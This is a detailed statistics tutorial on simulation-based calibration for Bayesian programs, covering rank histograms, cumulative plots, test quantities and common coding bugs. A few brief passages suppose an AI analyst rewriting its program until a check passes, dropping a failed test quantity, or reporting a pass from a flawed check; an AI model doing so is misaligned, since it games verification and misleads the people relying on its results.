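A U-shaped rank histogram means the posterior is too narrow, so the true value often lies below or above nearly all the draws. Correlated draws also pile ranks up at the ends, so the analyst should check the thinning before attributing the shape to the model.

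A hump means the posterior is too wide, so the true value usually lands near the middle of the draws. The hump from the mistyped 4 is shallow, although the program's posterior standard deviation is 47% too large, because the same mistake also pulls the estimates too far towards zero. This increases their typical error from 0.535 to 0.66, which offsets part of the excess width.

A sloped rank histogram means the posterior is biased, and the histogram rises in the direction opposite to the bias. If a program's draws are too low, the true value lies above most of them and its rank is high.

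Different parameters of the same model can have different rank histograms. Stan's user's guide fits a normal model to data simulated from a Student-t distribution, which produces more extreme values than the normal. The ranks for the mean look uniform, but the ranks for the scale are much too low because the program overestimates the scale to account for the extreme values. The guide's code for its passing example uses the same Student-t simulator by mistake, although the text describes normal data, so a person or AI who copies the code will see the check fail.

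Chance makes every histogram uneven. In the table's first row, each count would typically vary by about 13. Talts and colleagues draw a grey band that should contain 99% of the bins if the ranks are uniform. With 1,000 data sets and 20 bins, the expected count is 50 and the band runs from roughly 33 to 69. Even with a correct program, at least one bin will fall outside the band about 18% of the time.

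They suggest about 20 simulated data sets per bin. They also recommend 1,023 draws rather than 1,000, because 1,023 draws give 1,024 possible ranks, which can be halved repeatedly to form equal bins.

A chi-squared test can replace visual inspection. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the bins and compares the total with a threshold. The total doesn't depend on the order of the bins, so a smooth hump scores no higher than the same deviations scattered at random. For the mistyped 4 with 100 data sets and five bins, the total would average about 6.8, below the 5% threshold of 9.5. Talts and colleagues found that such tests do not perform well, since real faults produce only a few shapes and the tests don't take those shapes into account.

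### Cumulative plots

Whether a histogram shows a departure from uniformity can depend on the number of bins. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, plot the same 250 values twice. With 20 bins, every bar stays inside its 95% interval, but with 50 bins some fall outside.

They recommend a cumulative plot, which needs no bins. For each point z between 0 and 1, the curve gives the share of ranks that fall in the lowest fraction z of the range. If the ranks are uniform, the curve follows the diagonal, with 20% of ranks in the lowest fifth and 40% in the lowest two fifths. Subtracting the diagonal gives a difference plot, in which the line for a correct program fluctuates around zero.

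The analyst then needs to know how much random variation to expect. If the program is correct, the number of ranks in the lowest fraction z follows a binomial distribution with S trials and probability z. With 1,000 data sets, 200 ± 25 ranks should fall in the lowest fifth 95% of the time. But the curve can stray outside its band at any of many points, so a band that holds 95% of the time at each point would reject far more than 5% of correct programs.

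Säilynoja and colleagues widen the band until it contains the whole curve 95% of the time. They simulate many sets of S uniform values and, for each set's curve, record the probability of the most improbable count under its binomial distribution. They then use the 5th percentile of these probabilities as the new level for every point. This accounts for the correlation between neighbouring points on a curve. For 1,000 values, the simulation took 75 seconds on a 2015 laptop, and a faster method they also propose took 10 seconds.

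The four programs in the table are easy to tell apart on a difference plot. The curve for the biased program stays below zero and is −0.49 at z = 0.8, because only 31% of the ranks are in the lowest four fifths. The curve for the mistyped 4 is −0.04 at z = 0.2 and +0.04 at z = 0.8. When the posterior is too narrow, the signs are reversed, with +0.12 at z = 0.2 and −0.12 at z = 0.8.

Cumulative plots also reveal small, persistent deviations. The documentation of the SBC R package includes a simulated fault in which a few estimates are far too low. With 50 simulated data sets, the fault is invisible in a histogram with the default bins. It appears with 100 bins, but then other faults become harder to see. On a cumulative plot from 1,000 data sets, the slight shortage of low ranks adds up, and the curve leaves the band by the halfway point. The shape of the curve is harder to connect with a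 type of fault than the shape of a histogram, so it makes sense to look at both plots.

### How many simulated data sets are enough?

How many data sets to simulate depends on how small an error the analyst needs to detect. If the true coverage is 90%, the estimated coverage has a standard error of 0.03 with 100 data sets and 0.0095 with 1,000. An estimate of 87% is therefore unremarkable with 100 data sets but clear evidence of a problem with 1,000.

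Large errors show up with few data sets. The program that assumes the wrong offset would put about seven of its first ten ranks in the top fifth, and a correct program would put that many there less than once in 1,000 attempts. The mistyped 4 is much harder to detect. Averaged over the prior, the resulting 90% intervals contain the true value 94.9% of the time. That is 1.6 standard errors above 90% with 100 data sets and 5 with 1,000. An analyst who checked only the coverage of this interval would need about 250 data sets for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% level.

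Modrák increases the number of simulated data sets in stages. For his model of animal counts, he fits one, then ten, then 100, and combines each batch with the earlier ones. At one stage, eight usable fits show no obvious problems, but the 90% interval for the proportion of the two subspecies could still contain the true value anywhere from 40% to 93% of the time. For the full model, he fits 200 data sets. The 90% interval for one parameter then has 88% coverage, with an uncertainty range of 82% to 91%, and he fits 300 more data sets to narrow that range.

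This approach saves time on programs with obvious faults, but each extra look at the results is another chance for a false alarm. When Modrák and colleagues tracked a correct posterior as the number of simulated data sets grew, its results occasionally crossed the 5% rejection threshold, usually by a small margin. Testing more parameters also makes false alarms more likely. If a model has 20 parameters, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Cook and colleagues adjust for this by grouping related parameters and multiplying each group's p-value by the number of groups.

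An automated pipeline needs a much lower rate of false alarms, especially if an AI analyst responds to each one by rewriting the program. Gandy and Scott propose a test for such settings with up to seven rounds. In the first round, the program fails if the p-value is below about 0.0000014 and passes if it is above about 0.15. Anything in between leads to another round, with four times as many simulations as the first, and the failure threshold rises each time. The overall chance of rejecting a correct program is at most 1 in 100,000. A correct program passes in the first round about 85% of the time, so the extra rounds add about 68.5% to the expected computing time.

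### Cost and cheaper variants

The total computing time is roughly the number of simulated data sets times the time for one fit. The fits are independent, so dividing them among P processors cuts the waiting time by a factor of P. The table assumes 30 seconds per fit.

| Simulated data sets | Standard error of 90% coverage | One processor | 50 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
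| 100 | 0.03 | 50 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 8.3 hours | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 3.5 days | 1.7 hours |

Cutting the standard error to a third takes about nine times as much computing. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 data sets for their simpler examples and 1,000 for a computationally demanding spatial model, and no example took more than a few hours on a computing cluster. But if a model takes six hours to fit, 100 data sets would occupy one processor for 25 days.

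Memory can also run out. According to the SBC R package manual, 1,000 fits of even a fairly simple model can exceed 32 gigabytes. The software can discard the fits and keep only the ranks and summaries, but then the analyst can't go back and inspect a suspicious fit.

Taking fewer draws from each posterior saves time and makes the check somewhat less sensitive, but does not by itself cause false alarms. The time saved is limited with Stan, which needs a warm-up phase to tune its sampler to each new data set, however few draws the analyst keeps.

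Gandy and Scott avoid the warm-up and the thinning with a different way of computing ranks. Their test relies on the fact that the true value is already a draw from the posterior, so a chain that starts there is in the right place from the first step. For a chain of five values, the test works as follows:

1. Pick a position from 1 to 5 at random.
2. Draw a true value from the prior, simulate data from it and put the true value in that position.
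3. Run the sampler outwards from the true value in both directions until all five positions are full.
4. Record the rank of the true value among the five.

If the sampler is correct, the ranks are exactly uniform even though the draws are correlated. The random position is essential because the first value of a correlated chain does not have a uniform rank. Each rank takes four sampler steps, so 500 ranks take 2,000, fewer than many analysts use for a single fit.

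The test requires a reversible sampler, meaning one whose chains look the same statistically when run backwards. Many common algorithms are reversible, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Samplers that update parameters one after another in a fixed order generally are not, and in Gandy and Scott's experiments the test rejected a correct sampler of this kind 77% of the time. When the sampler chose the order at random, the false alarm rate was about 1%, as intended.

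The short chains also test less than ordinary SBC does. They check only whether each step of the sampler leaves the posterior unchanged, so a correct sampler that moves extremely slowly will pass. Modrák and colleagues consider the method less relevant for samplers that need a long warm-up, such as Stan's. That makes it most useful to someone who has written a new sampler. An analyst who wants to know whether a Stan program's output is reliable still needs full fits.

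### Which failed fits can be discarded?

In a large batch of fits, some will usually crash or produce divergences. An analyst can leave these out of the histogram as long as the decision to discard a fit depends on the simulated data and not on the true parameter values. The documentation of the SBC R package gives a proof.

Let a = 1 mean that the analyst keeps a data set, and let the probability of keeping it be a function of y alone. By Bayes's rule,

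p(θ | y, a = 1) = p(a = 1 | y) p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(a = 1 | y) p(y | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′ = p(θ | y)

The factor p(a = 1 | y) does not depend on θ, so it cancels, and the true values behind the remaining data sets are still draws from their posteriors. If the probability of keeping a data set also depended on θ, the factor would stay inside the integral, and the true values would no longer be draws from the posterior that the program computes.

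The package's documentation tests the rule on a model much like the one for the ten readings, with a Normal prior of standard deviation 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1. One simulator keeps only true values above 3, and SBC fails clearly with 200 data sets even though the program and the sampler are correct. The other keeps only data sets whose readings average more than 5, fewer than 1 in 100. SBC passes with 1,000 of these, because the ranks are uniform for each data set separately, so it doesn't matter which ones the analyst selects.

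Divergences, a high R-hat and crashes all count as functions of the data, since the sampler is never given the true value. But if the analyst starts the chains at the true value to speed things up, whether a fit fails may depend on that value. Discarding a fit because its estimate is far from the truth breaks the rule. The proof also covers only the true values, and does not guarantee that the draws from the remaining fits are sound. A chain that misses a difficult region of the posterior may have no divergences and still give biased draws.

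Modrák applied the rule to a model of animal counts. Of 100 fits, 31 had divergences, and he dropped them. In several of these, the simulator had given the two subspecies nearly the same average count, so the data did not really come from a mixture. For the full model, 51 of 200 fits had divergences, and he filtered the data before fitting. Counts from a single subspecies have a variance about equal to their mean, and all the divergences occurred when the ratio of variance to mean was low. He therefore changed the simulator to replace any data set with a ratio below 1.8. Only one of the next 200 fits had a divergence, and he spent no computing time on fits that were likely to fail.

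With the filter, SBC covers only data that would pass it. If the real counts had a ratio of 1.3, Modrák's uniform ranks would provide no assurance about them, so an analyst has to apply the same filter to the real data before relying on the result. Scripts that catch errors and move on to the next data set also discard fits, often unintentionally.

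## Which quantities should be ranked?

SBC ranks one number at a time, and a program can be badly wrong even when the ranks of all its parameters look perfect. The simplest example is a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior.

### A program that returns the prior

Suppose a bug removes the likelihood from the ten-readings program, so it draws θ from Normal(0, 1) whatever the readings are. The simulator draws the true value from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform and the program passes SBC.

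The posterior is wrong for practically every data set, but the errors cancel across data sets. When the readings average more than zero, the true value is usually positive and exceeds most of the draws, and when they average less than zero, it usually falls below most of them. The table shows roughly how the ranks would be distributed for 1,000 data sets with 999 draws each.

| Data sets | 0–199 | 200–399 | 400–599 | 600–799 | 800–999 |
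|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average above zero (500) | 6 | 42 | 100 | 158 | 194 |
| Average below zero (500) | 194 | 158 | 100 | 42 | 6 |
| All (1,000) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Ignoring only part of the data has the same effect. A program that drops the tenth reading computes a correct posterior for the other nine, and the true value is a draw from that posterior too. Modrák and colleagues prove more generally that if a program loses some aspect of the data, for instance by dropping or rounding points, but handles the rest correctly, it passes SBC on every quantity that doesn't depend on the lost part.

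Modrák describes meeting this problem in his own work in a Stan forum thread, *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters*. An indexing error made his model ignore the last data point in each group, and the model still passed SBC. He later built an example around a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The first version leaves the intercept out of the likelihood, so the intercept's posterior is the same as its prior and its ranks can never fail SBC. With 20 simulated data sets, the ranks of the other coefficients look only slightly suspicious. A plot of estimates against true values complements SBC by showing the fault at once, because the estimated intercept stays the same whatever the true one is.

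Many authors have treated this gap as a limit of SBC itself. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) still warns that a model returning the prior would pass any joint calibration test. This is true of the tests it describes, which rank quantities that depend only on the parameters.

### Ranking quantities that depend on the data

Modrák and colleagues address this problem by letting the test quantity depend on the data as well as the parameters. The analyst picks a function f(θ, y), computes it for the true θ and for each posterior draw using the same simulated data y, and ranks the true θ's result among those from the draws. A correct program still produces uniform ranks, because the argument for parameters applies to any such function.

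One such function equals θ when the average reading is above zero and −θ when it is below. With this function, the errors in the table add up instead of cancelling, and about 388 of the 1,000 ranks fall in the top fifth. But the analyst has to guess how to split the data sets. Checking each group of data sets separately also works. Modrák and colleagues find this rarely practical, though, because each group has fewer ranks and there are more tests to run.

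One function works for every possible error. Let p(θ | y) be the density of the correct posterior and q(θ | y) the density that the program's draws actually follow. The function is their ratio:

g(θ, y) = p(θ | y) / q(θ | y)

Modrák and colleagues prove that a program passes SBC on g if and only if p and q are equal, except possibly on a set of values with zero probability. The ratio is above 1 where the program puts too little probability and below 1 where it puts too much. True values come from p, so they land in the high-ratio regions more often than the program's draws do. To see this, pick a threshold s of at most 1. Because p = gq, the chance that g ≤ s is higher for a draw than for a true value by

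∫ q(θ | y) (1 − g(θ, y)) dθ, taken over the values of θ where g ≤ s

This can't be negative, because g is at most 1 throughout that region. A similar argument covers thresholds above 1. An error therefore pushes the ranks up whatever the data set, so errors in different data sets can't cancel.

The ratio is not useful in practice because computing it requires the correct posterior density, and an analyst who had that could compare it with q directly. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the joint likelihood of all the data, p(y | θ), which is an important part of the ratio and usually easy to compute.

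For some faults, the likelihood gives the same ranks as the ratio. If the program returns the prior, then q(θ | y) = p(θ), and Bayes's rule gives g = p(y | θ)/p(y). The denominator is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect the ranks. The mistyped 4 in effect replaces the likelihood with its fourth root, so the ratio is proportional to the likelihood to the power ¾, which also gives the same ranks. If the program drops the tenth reading, the ratio is instead proportional to the likelihood of that reading alone.

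In the ten-readings model, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to the average reading. A correct program would put 20% of the likelihood ranks in the top fifth, but about 53% fall there if the program returns the prior, and about 36% with the mistyped 4. An analyst who only counted the ranks in the top fifth would need about 55 data sets for an 80% chance of detecting the mistyped 4 at the 5% level. An analyst who checked the coverage of the 90% interval would need about 250.

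Analysts usually rank the log-likelihood, because a product of many small probabilities can be too small for a computer to store. Strictly increasing functions such as the logarithm don't change the ranks, so ranking log σ as well as σ adds nothing to a check.

The code for the test quantity must use all the simulated data. Suppose the program's loop skips the last reading and an AI analyst copies that loop to compute the likelihood for SBC. The test quantity then doesn't depend on the last reading either, so the program passes despite the error. The likelihood should come from code written separately from the program, ideally alongside the simulator.

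### Six faults in a two-parameter model

Modrák and colleagues tried various test quantities on a model with two unknown means, μ₁ and μ₂. The prior for the means and the noise in the data are both normal, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Each simulated data set has three points, except in one test that uses 20. The exact posterior is known, so they could draw from it and introduce deliberate faults.

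| Fault | Ranks of μ₁ and μ₂ | Joint likelihood | Other quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Pass | Fails after a handful of data sets | Likelihoods of single points also fail quickly |
| Ignores 1 of 3 points | Pass | Fails after about 20 | The ignored point's own likelihood shows a larger discrepancy |
| Ignores 1 of 20 points | Pass | Small discrepancy even after 1,000 | The ignored point's own likelihood fails fairly quickly |
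| Loses the correlation | Pass | First to show a serious problem | Sum, difference and product fail fairly quickly |
| Adds a small random bias | Fail eventually | Fails noticeably sooner | The difference also fails noticeably sooner |
| Distorts the posterior according to the sign of the average | Pass | Fails only with many data sets | The absolute value of μ₁ fails almost at once |

The size of the fault explains the second and third rows. Dropping one of three points makes the posterior standard deviation of each mean 15% too large, while dropping one of 20 makes it 2.5% too large. The ignored point's own likelihood works better than the likelihood of all 20 points, which mixes the one informative term with 19 others. Losing one point in 20 may not matter much for the estimates, but the same indexing error would affect them more in groups of two or three.

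Programs with the lost correlation draw μ₁ and μ₂ independently, each from its correct distribution. This fault is realistic, because mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, never captures correlations. The ranks of the separate means can't reveal it, but the ranks of the difference μ₁ − μ₂ can, because independent draws give the difference a standard deviation of 0.71 when its posterior standard deviation should be 0.32.

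Ranking the difference also helps detect the random bias, in which Modrák and colleagues shifted each mean by a new random amount (standard deviation 0.3) in every simulation. The typical error in μ₁ rises only from 0.5 to 0.58, while the typical error in the difference rises from 0.32 to 0.53.

They had to construct the last fault carefully. When the data used to estimate a mean have an average above zero, the program shifts its draws upwards so that half of them fall in the top quarter of the correct posterior. Otherwise, it shifts them downwards in the same way. The true mean then lies below the middle draw 75% of the time when the draws are shifted upwards and 25% of the time when they are shifted downwards, so its ranks are exactly uniform overall. Taking the absolute value reverses the order of negative values, so the errors from the two groups add up instead of cancelling.

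Modrák and colleagues could not find even a remotely plausible bug that such a transformation was best at detecting. They take this as anecdotal evidence that ranking a few well-chosen quantities detects the mistakes people actually make. This is less reassuring when an AI analyst rewrites its program until the check passes, because that process tends to leave in the faults the check misses.

### What extra quantities cost

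Ranking another quantity takes almost no computing time if the analyst has kept the posterior draws. Modrák ranked the log-likelihood for his 20 logistic regression fits without refitting any of them, and the ranks showed a clear failure.

Ranking more quantities makes real faults harder to detect, because the analyst has to correct for the extra false alarms. Suppose an analyst ranks ten quantities and divides the 5% threshold by ten. Detecting the mistyped 4 from the likelihood ranks in the top fifth then takes about 90 data sets instead of 55. That is still far fewer than 250, so adding a useful quantity is worthwhile despite the correction, but adding a long list of uninformative ones is not. Modrák and colleagues add that quantities computed from the same inputs tend to fail together, which makes the correction less urgent.

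The likelihood isn't always the best quantity to rank. In a later version of Modrák's logistic regression, the intercept mistakenly has two priors, and ranking the log-likelihood doesn't reveal the problem any sooner than ranking the intercept. By the theorem, this happens because the program's likelihood is correct, so the ratio g depends only on the intercept.

Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, replace the rank test with a trained classifier, so they don't have to choose quantities by hand. They report that the classifier usually detects errors better than SBC. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* describes a classifier of this kind that learns to distinguish true values from the program's draws, given the data. A perfect one would recover p(θ | y)/q(θ | y), the ratio in the theorem. The classifier needs enough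 simulated data sets to learn from, so the approach is better suited to neural networks that produce a posterior almost instantly than to Stan programs that take 30 seconds per fit.

### The data-averaged posterior is a different check

Some descriptions of SBC give the wrong condition. They state that if the analyst averages the posteriors for all the simulated data sets, the result should be the prior:

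p(θ) = ∫ p(θ | y) p(y) dy

The posterior averaged over data sets simulated from the model equals the prior, and Geweke's 2004 test relies on this equation. SBC instead checks whether each true value looks like a draw from the posterior for its own data set. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) describes SBC as a comparison of the averaged posterior with the prior. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, call the equation "the condition used in simulation-based calibration checking", although their algorithm correctly compares each true value with its own posterior draws. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) distinguishes the two checks as "marginal" and "conditional" SBC and notes that they are sensitive to different failures.

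Modrák and colleagues show the difference with a model of a single coin toss, where the chance of heads, θ, has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The correct posterior density is 2θ after heads and 2(1 − θ) after tails. If a program swaps the codes for heads and tails, it returns each posterior for the wrong outcome. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average of its two posteriors is ½ × 2(1 − θ) + ½ × 2θ = 1, which equals the prior, and the program passes the averaged check.

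The program clearly fails SBC. After heads, the true values average 2/3 and the program's draws average 1/3, and after tails these averages are reversed. About 35% of the ranks fall in the bottom fifth and another 35% in the top fifth. An AI analyst that wrote its check from the wrong description could therefore swap two outcome codes and still report a pass.

A program that draws from the prior half the time and from the correct posterior the other half also has the right average but fails SBC. A 2019 article had claimed that SBC could not detect this. One can also construct posteriors that pass SBC on θ but have the wrong average. Modrák and colleagues suspect that these are mostly contrived, so also running the averaged check would add little.

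### Quantities calculated after fitting

Analyses often report a quantity calculated from the parameters, and the formula for it may be wrong even when the posterior is correct. Sennhenn-Reulen (2025), in *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*, gives the example of tree growth in different forest stands. The model predicts the growth of a tree with diameter x as exp(β₀ + β₁x + γ), where the stand effect γ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An analyst who wants the average growth across stands might set γ to zero and report exp(β₀ + β₁x). But a positive γ raises growth by more than an equally large negative γ lowers it, so the correct average is higher, exp(β₀ + β₁x + σ²/2). If σ is 0.5, the simpler formula gives an answer 12% too low.

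Ordinary SBC can't detect a wrong formula if the analyst applies it to both the true parameters and the posterior draws. The ranks are still uniform, because SBC works for any function of the parameters.

Sennhenn-Reulen's QOI-Check calculates the quantity of interest one way from the true parameters and another way from the posterior draws. In one version, the analyst uses the true parameters to simulate outcomes for a new population, such as 200 new stands with one tree each, and ranks their average among the values that the formula gives for the posterior draws. If the formula is right for that population, the ranks should be close to uniform, though not exactly, because an average of 200 simulated trees has some random error. The other version applies the formula to the true parameters and simulates outcomes from the posterior draws. Either way, the analyst has to state which population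 the reported number describes.

### A default list for an AI analyst

Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the individual parameters and the joint likelihood by default, along with a small number of other quantities. The person who requests the analysis should fix the list before the first fit, so that an AI analyst can't drop a quantity after it fails. A reasonable list is:

1. Each parameter. In a model with hundreds, the main ones and a sample of the rest are enough.
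2. The joint log-likelihood of all the simulated data, computed by code that is separate from the fitted program.
3. The log-likelihood of a few single points, such as the last one in a group, if the program uses complicated indexing.
4. The log density of the prior, if the program transforms or constrains its parameters. In a test by Modrák and colleagues on ordered proportions, it exposed an error much sooner than the likelihood did.
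5. A difference or product of two parameters, if the conclusion depends on how they vary together.
6. The number that the analysis will report, with a QOI-Check if a formula produces it after the fit.

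## Which coding and sampling errors does it expose?

An analyst who knows how common mistakes show up in the ranks can find the faulty line faster after a failed check. Developers who have language models write statistical code expect such mistakes. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language model description into a sampler. The system's checklist covers wrong parameterizations, omitted intercepts, parameters that never change and updates in the wrong order.

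A program with any of these errors can still compile and return numbers. The errors differ in how many simulated data sets it takes to find them and in whether R-hat and divergences give a warning first.

### Wrong parameterization

Stan accepts any positive number as the scale of a normal distribution, so a model with the mistyped `normal(theta, 4)` runs without an error message. The model's posterior standard deviation, 0.784, and posterior mean, 0.385ȳ, determine the coverage of its 90% intervals.

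The average reading is θ + e, where e has variance 4/10 = 0.4. The program estimates θ as 0.385 times this average, so its error is θ − 0.385(θ + e) = 0.615θ − 0.385e. Since θ has variance 1 over the prior, the error has standard deviation √(0.615² + 0.385² × 0.4) = 0.662. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.784 = 1.29 on each side, or 1.95 standard deviations of the error. Because the error is normally distributed, the interval contains the true value 94.9% of the time.

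With 100 simulated data sets, that excess over 90% is hard to tell from chance, since a correct program covers the truth in at least 95 of them about 6% of the time. With 1,000 data sets, the excess is unmistakable.

The same confusion has a different effect when the program also estimates the noise. *SBC* (2022), the blog post that introduced the SBC R package, demonstrates the error with `normal(mu, sigma^2)` and 50 simulated data sets. The program fits `sigma^2` to the spread of the readings, so `sigma^2` matches the true standard deviation. The estimate of sigma is therefore 2 when the true value is 4, and 0.5 when the true value is 0.25. The posterior for mu barely changes, but the ranks of sigma are too high when its true value is above 1 and too low when it is below 1.

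It is easier to detect confusion between the two forms of the gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities such as waiting times. One form uses a scale and the other a rate, which is one over the scale. Stan uses the rate, but in *bad parametrization*, an exercise for users of the SBC R package, the program passes the scale. A true scale of 3 then produces an estimate of about 1/3. Ten simulated data sets of 40 points each are enough to reveal the error, which appears in the cumulative plot for the scale parameter.

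The simulator in that exercise draws the scale from a lognormal distribution with median 1, so scales above 3 are exactly as common as scales below 1/3. If the program uses the same prior, its posteriors average out to that prior, so checking the averaged posterior would never reveal the error.

Some coding errors are large enough to detect with a single data set. One fault that Xu and colleagues planted in their test programs fixed the noise standard deviation at 0.05. In the ten-readings program, this would shrink the posterior standard deviation to 0.016, and the 90% intervals would contain the true value about 3% of the time.

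Xu and colleagues also planted errors in the link, the curve that turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability or an average count. In one version, the program used the sum itself as the probability. Near a probability of one half, a logistic coefficient of 1 changes the probability by about 0.25 per unit of the predictor, so this program reports a coefficient of about 0.25 instead. Their combined checks on fit and sampling caught only 26% of link errors of this kind, because the faulty program often matched the average and spread of the data. SBC with a separately written simulator compares the true coefficients directly with the posterior draws, and large true coefficients would rank far too high or too low among those draws.

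### A missing or wrong Jacobian

Samplers work best on quantities that can take any value, so programs often sample an unconstrained quantity and transform it into the parameter. The transformation stretches some regions and squeezes others, so the program has to multiply the density by a correction factor, the Jacobian determinant.

Suppose x should be uniform between 0 and 1, and the program samples u between 0 and 1 and sets x = u². If the program omits the Jacobian, the derivative dx/du = 2u, then u is uniform and half the values of x fall below 0.25. When the program includes it, a quarter do, as they should.

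Stan makes this correction automatically for its built-in types, but analysts who write their own transformation have to supply it. Modrák and colleagues take a case from a discussion on the Stan forum, where a user needed four proportions that add up to 1 and are in increasing order. They wrote three programs for it. One of them samples three increasing positive numbers v₁, v₂ and v₃ and computes

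s = 1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + exp(v₃), x₁ = 1/s, xₖ = exp(vₖ₋₁)/s for k = 2, 3, 4

The derivation ends with the Jacobian exp(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/s³, but the exponent of s should be 4.

Because x₁ = 1/s, the missing factor equals x₁. The program therefore draws from the correct posterior divided by x₁, which favours small values of the smallest proportion. Without data, the program's average for x₁ is 0.064, compared with 0.101 under the prior. The ten counts in each simulated data set should narrow this gap. Modrák and colleagues say that an informal check would probably have missed the bias, because the estimates were only somewhat off.

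SBC detected the error within a few hundred simulated data sets. The ranks of x₁ and of the log prior density failed soonest, while those of the likelihood took much longer to fail. The ranks of x₁ failed early because x₁ is proportional here to the density ratio g, which in theory detects any error. The other two programs passed, and so did the faulty one after Modrák and colleagues corrected the exponent.

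Modrák and colleagues consider SBC most useful for problems like this one. The program requires a long derivation, but the simulator only draws four proportions from a standard distribution and sorts them.

### A mixture model, one bug at a time

Modrák builds his model of animal counts in two pieces, a mixture of two subspecies and a logistic regression that predicts which subspecies is present, and each piece goes through several faulty versions. The first mixture program, which assumes that all the counts belong to the same subspecies, goes wrong because the function that computes the likelihood of a list returns one total. The program therefore mixes two totals:

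θ × Πp(yₙ | μ₁) + (1 − θ) × Πp(yₙ | μ₂)

The intended model mixes the two subspecies separately for each count:

Π [θ p(yₙ | μ₁) + (1 − θ) p(yₙ | μ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the logarithms of the average counts, and θ is the share of the first subspecies. In the faulty version, all the counts inform one of the means, and the draws of the other mean spread over its whole prior.

Modrák puts the mixing function inside a loop over the counts and refits the same simulated data set. This time there are no divergences, and the estimates look reasonable. The z-score in the table is the true value minus the posterior mean, divided by the posterior standard deviation. Ranks run from 0 to 399.

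| Parameter | True value | Posterior mean | Posterior SD | z-score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 3.125 | 3.4 | 0.86 | −0.33 | 196 |
| μ₂ | 4.270 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 359 |
| θ | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.97 | 158 |

Every true value is within one standard deviation of its estimate, but R-hat is 2.1 and the effective sample size is 1.3. The likelihood stays the same if μ₁ and μ₂ swap places and θ becomes 1 − θ, so some chains settled on one arrangement and some on the other, a problem called label switching. Averaging over both arrangements puts each estimate about halfway between its two values, with a large standard deviation. The z-scores are therefore small even though the summary describes neither arrangement. Six of ten new data sets had an R-hat above 1.01.

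R-hat detects this problem only when the chains disagree. If each of four chains is equally likely to settle on either arrangement, all four settle on the same one in one fit out of eight, and R-hat is then close to 1. In half of those fits, the true μ₁ would belong to the other arrangement, and its rank would often be near 0 or the maximum. SBC would reveal this over many data sets.

Modrák removed the ambiguity by declaring the two means as an ordered pair in the program and sorting them in the simulator. Sorting is valid only because both means have the same prior. Of the next ten fits, two had divergences. In the worse one, the simulator had drawn 3.1 for both means, and the posterior for θ was concentrated near 0 and near 1, which left one of the means almost unconstrained. The program was correct, and after Modrák dropped such cases, the remaining 77 fits had ranks within the expected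 bounds.

The first program for the logistic regression leaves out the intercept. Modrák adds it as the coefficient of a predictor that always equals 1, but introduces a new error. One line gives the first coefficient, now the intercept, a normal prior with standard deviation 2, and the next line gives all coefficients, including the first, a normal prior with standard deviation 1. Stan accepts both lines and multiplies the two densities, so the intercept's prior has a standard deviation of 1/√(1/4 + 1) = 0.89. With only ten simulated data sets, the intercept's ranks already suggest a problem. After he restricts the second line to the other coefficients, neither the same ten data sets nor 200 new ones show a fault.

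The combined model then works on the first attempt, apart from divergences on data that barely look like a mixture. The 500 fits from the final check also show that with 50 counts, the 90% interval for the effect of one predictor excludes zero only about half the time, which may be a reason to collect more data in the planned study. Modrák warns that diagnosing the same mistakes in a 300-line program with 50 parameters can be practically impossible, so he recommends testing the pieces separately.

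### Unused parameters and wrong indices

If the code never uses a parameter, such as an intercept, or skips some readings, the parameter ranks can still be uniform. To find these errors, the analyst needs to check the ranks of a quantity such as the likelihood. An indexing error that assigns data to the wrong place is much easier to detect.

Suppose two laboratories each take ten readings, and each has its own θ. If the program swaps the laboratories' indices, it estimates each laboratory's θ from the other's readings. The posterior mean is then unrelated to the true value, and its typical error is √(1 + 0.714² × 1.4) = 1.31, but the program still reports a posterior standard deviation of 0.535. The 90% intervals contain the true value in only about half the data sets, so 20 or 30 simulations would usually be enough to expose the swap.

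The swap doesn't affect the sampler, since a posterior based on the wrong readings is as easy to explore as one based on the right ones.

### Mistakes in hand-written samplers

A Gibbs sampler updates one parameter at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the data and the current values of the others. The programmer derives these distributions on paper. If the noise variance has the common inverse-gamma prior, its update includes the term Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/2. If the code omits the division by 2, the data's contribution to that term doubles, and with a weak prior the estimated noise variance is nearly twice what it should be. The chain quickly converges to this wrong distribution, so R-hat is close to 1, but in SBC the ranks of the variance pile up at the low end.

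Zou and colleagues have their system use Gibbs updates only when necessary, because an AI's derivation may contain errors that are difficult to detect.

The order of updates matters too. Suppose two parameters each have a posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A correct Gibbs sampler alternates between

a = 0.8b + 0.6ε₁ and b = 0.8a + 0.6ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are new standard normal draws, and the second update uses the a that the sampler has just drawn. A programmer who computes both updates from the old values makes a small change to the code with a large effect. Each parameter still has the correct variance, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. But the covariance of the new pair is only 0.64 times that of the old pair, so it shrinks to zero over repeated steps. The sampler ends up drawing two independent parameters, each with exactly the right distribution.

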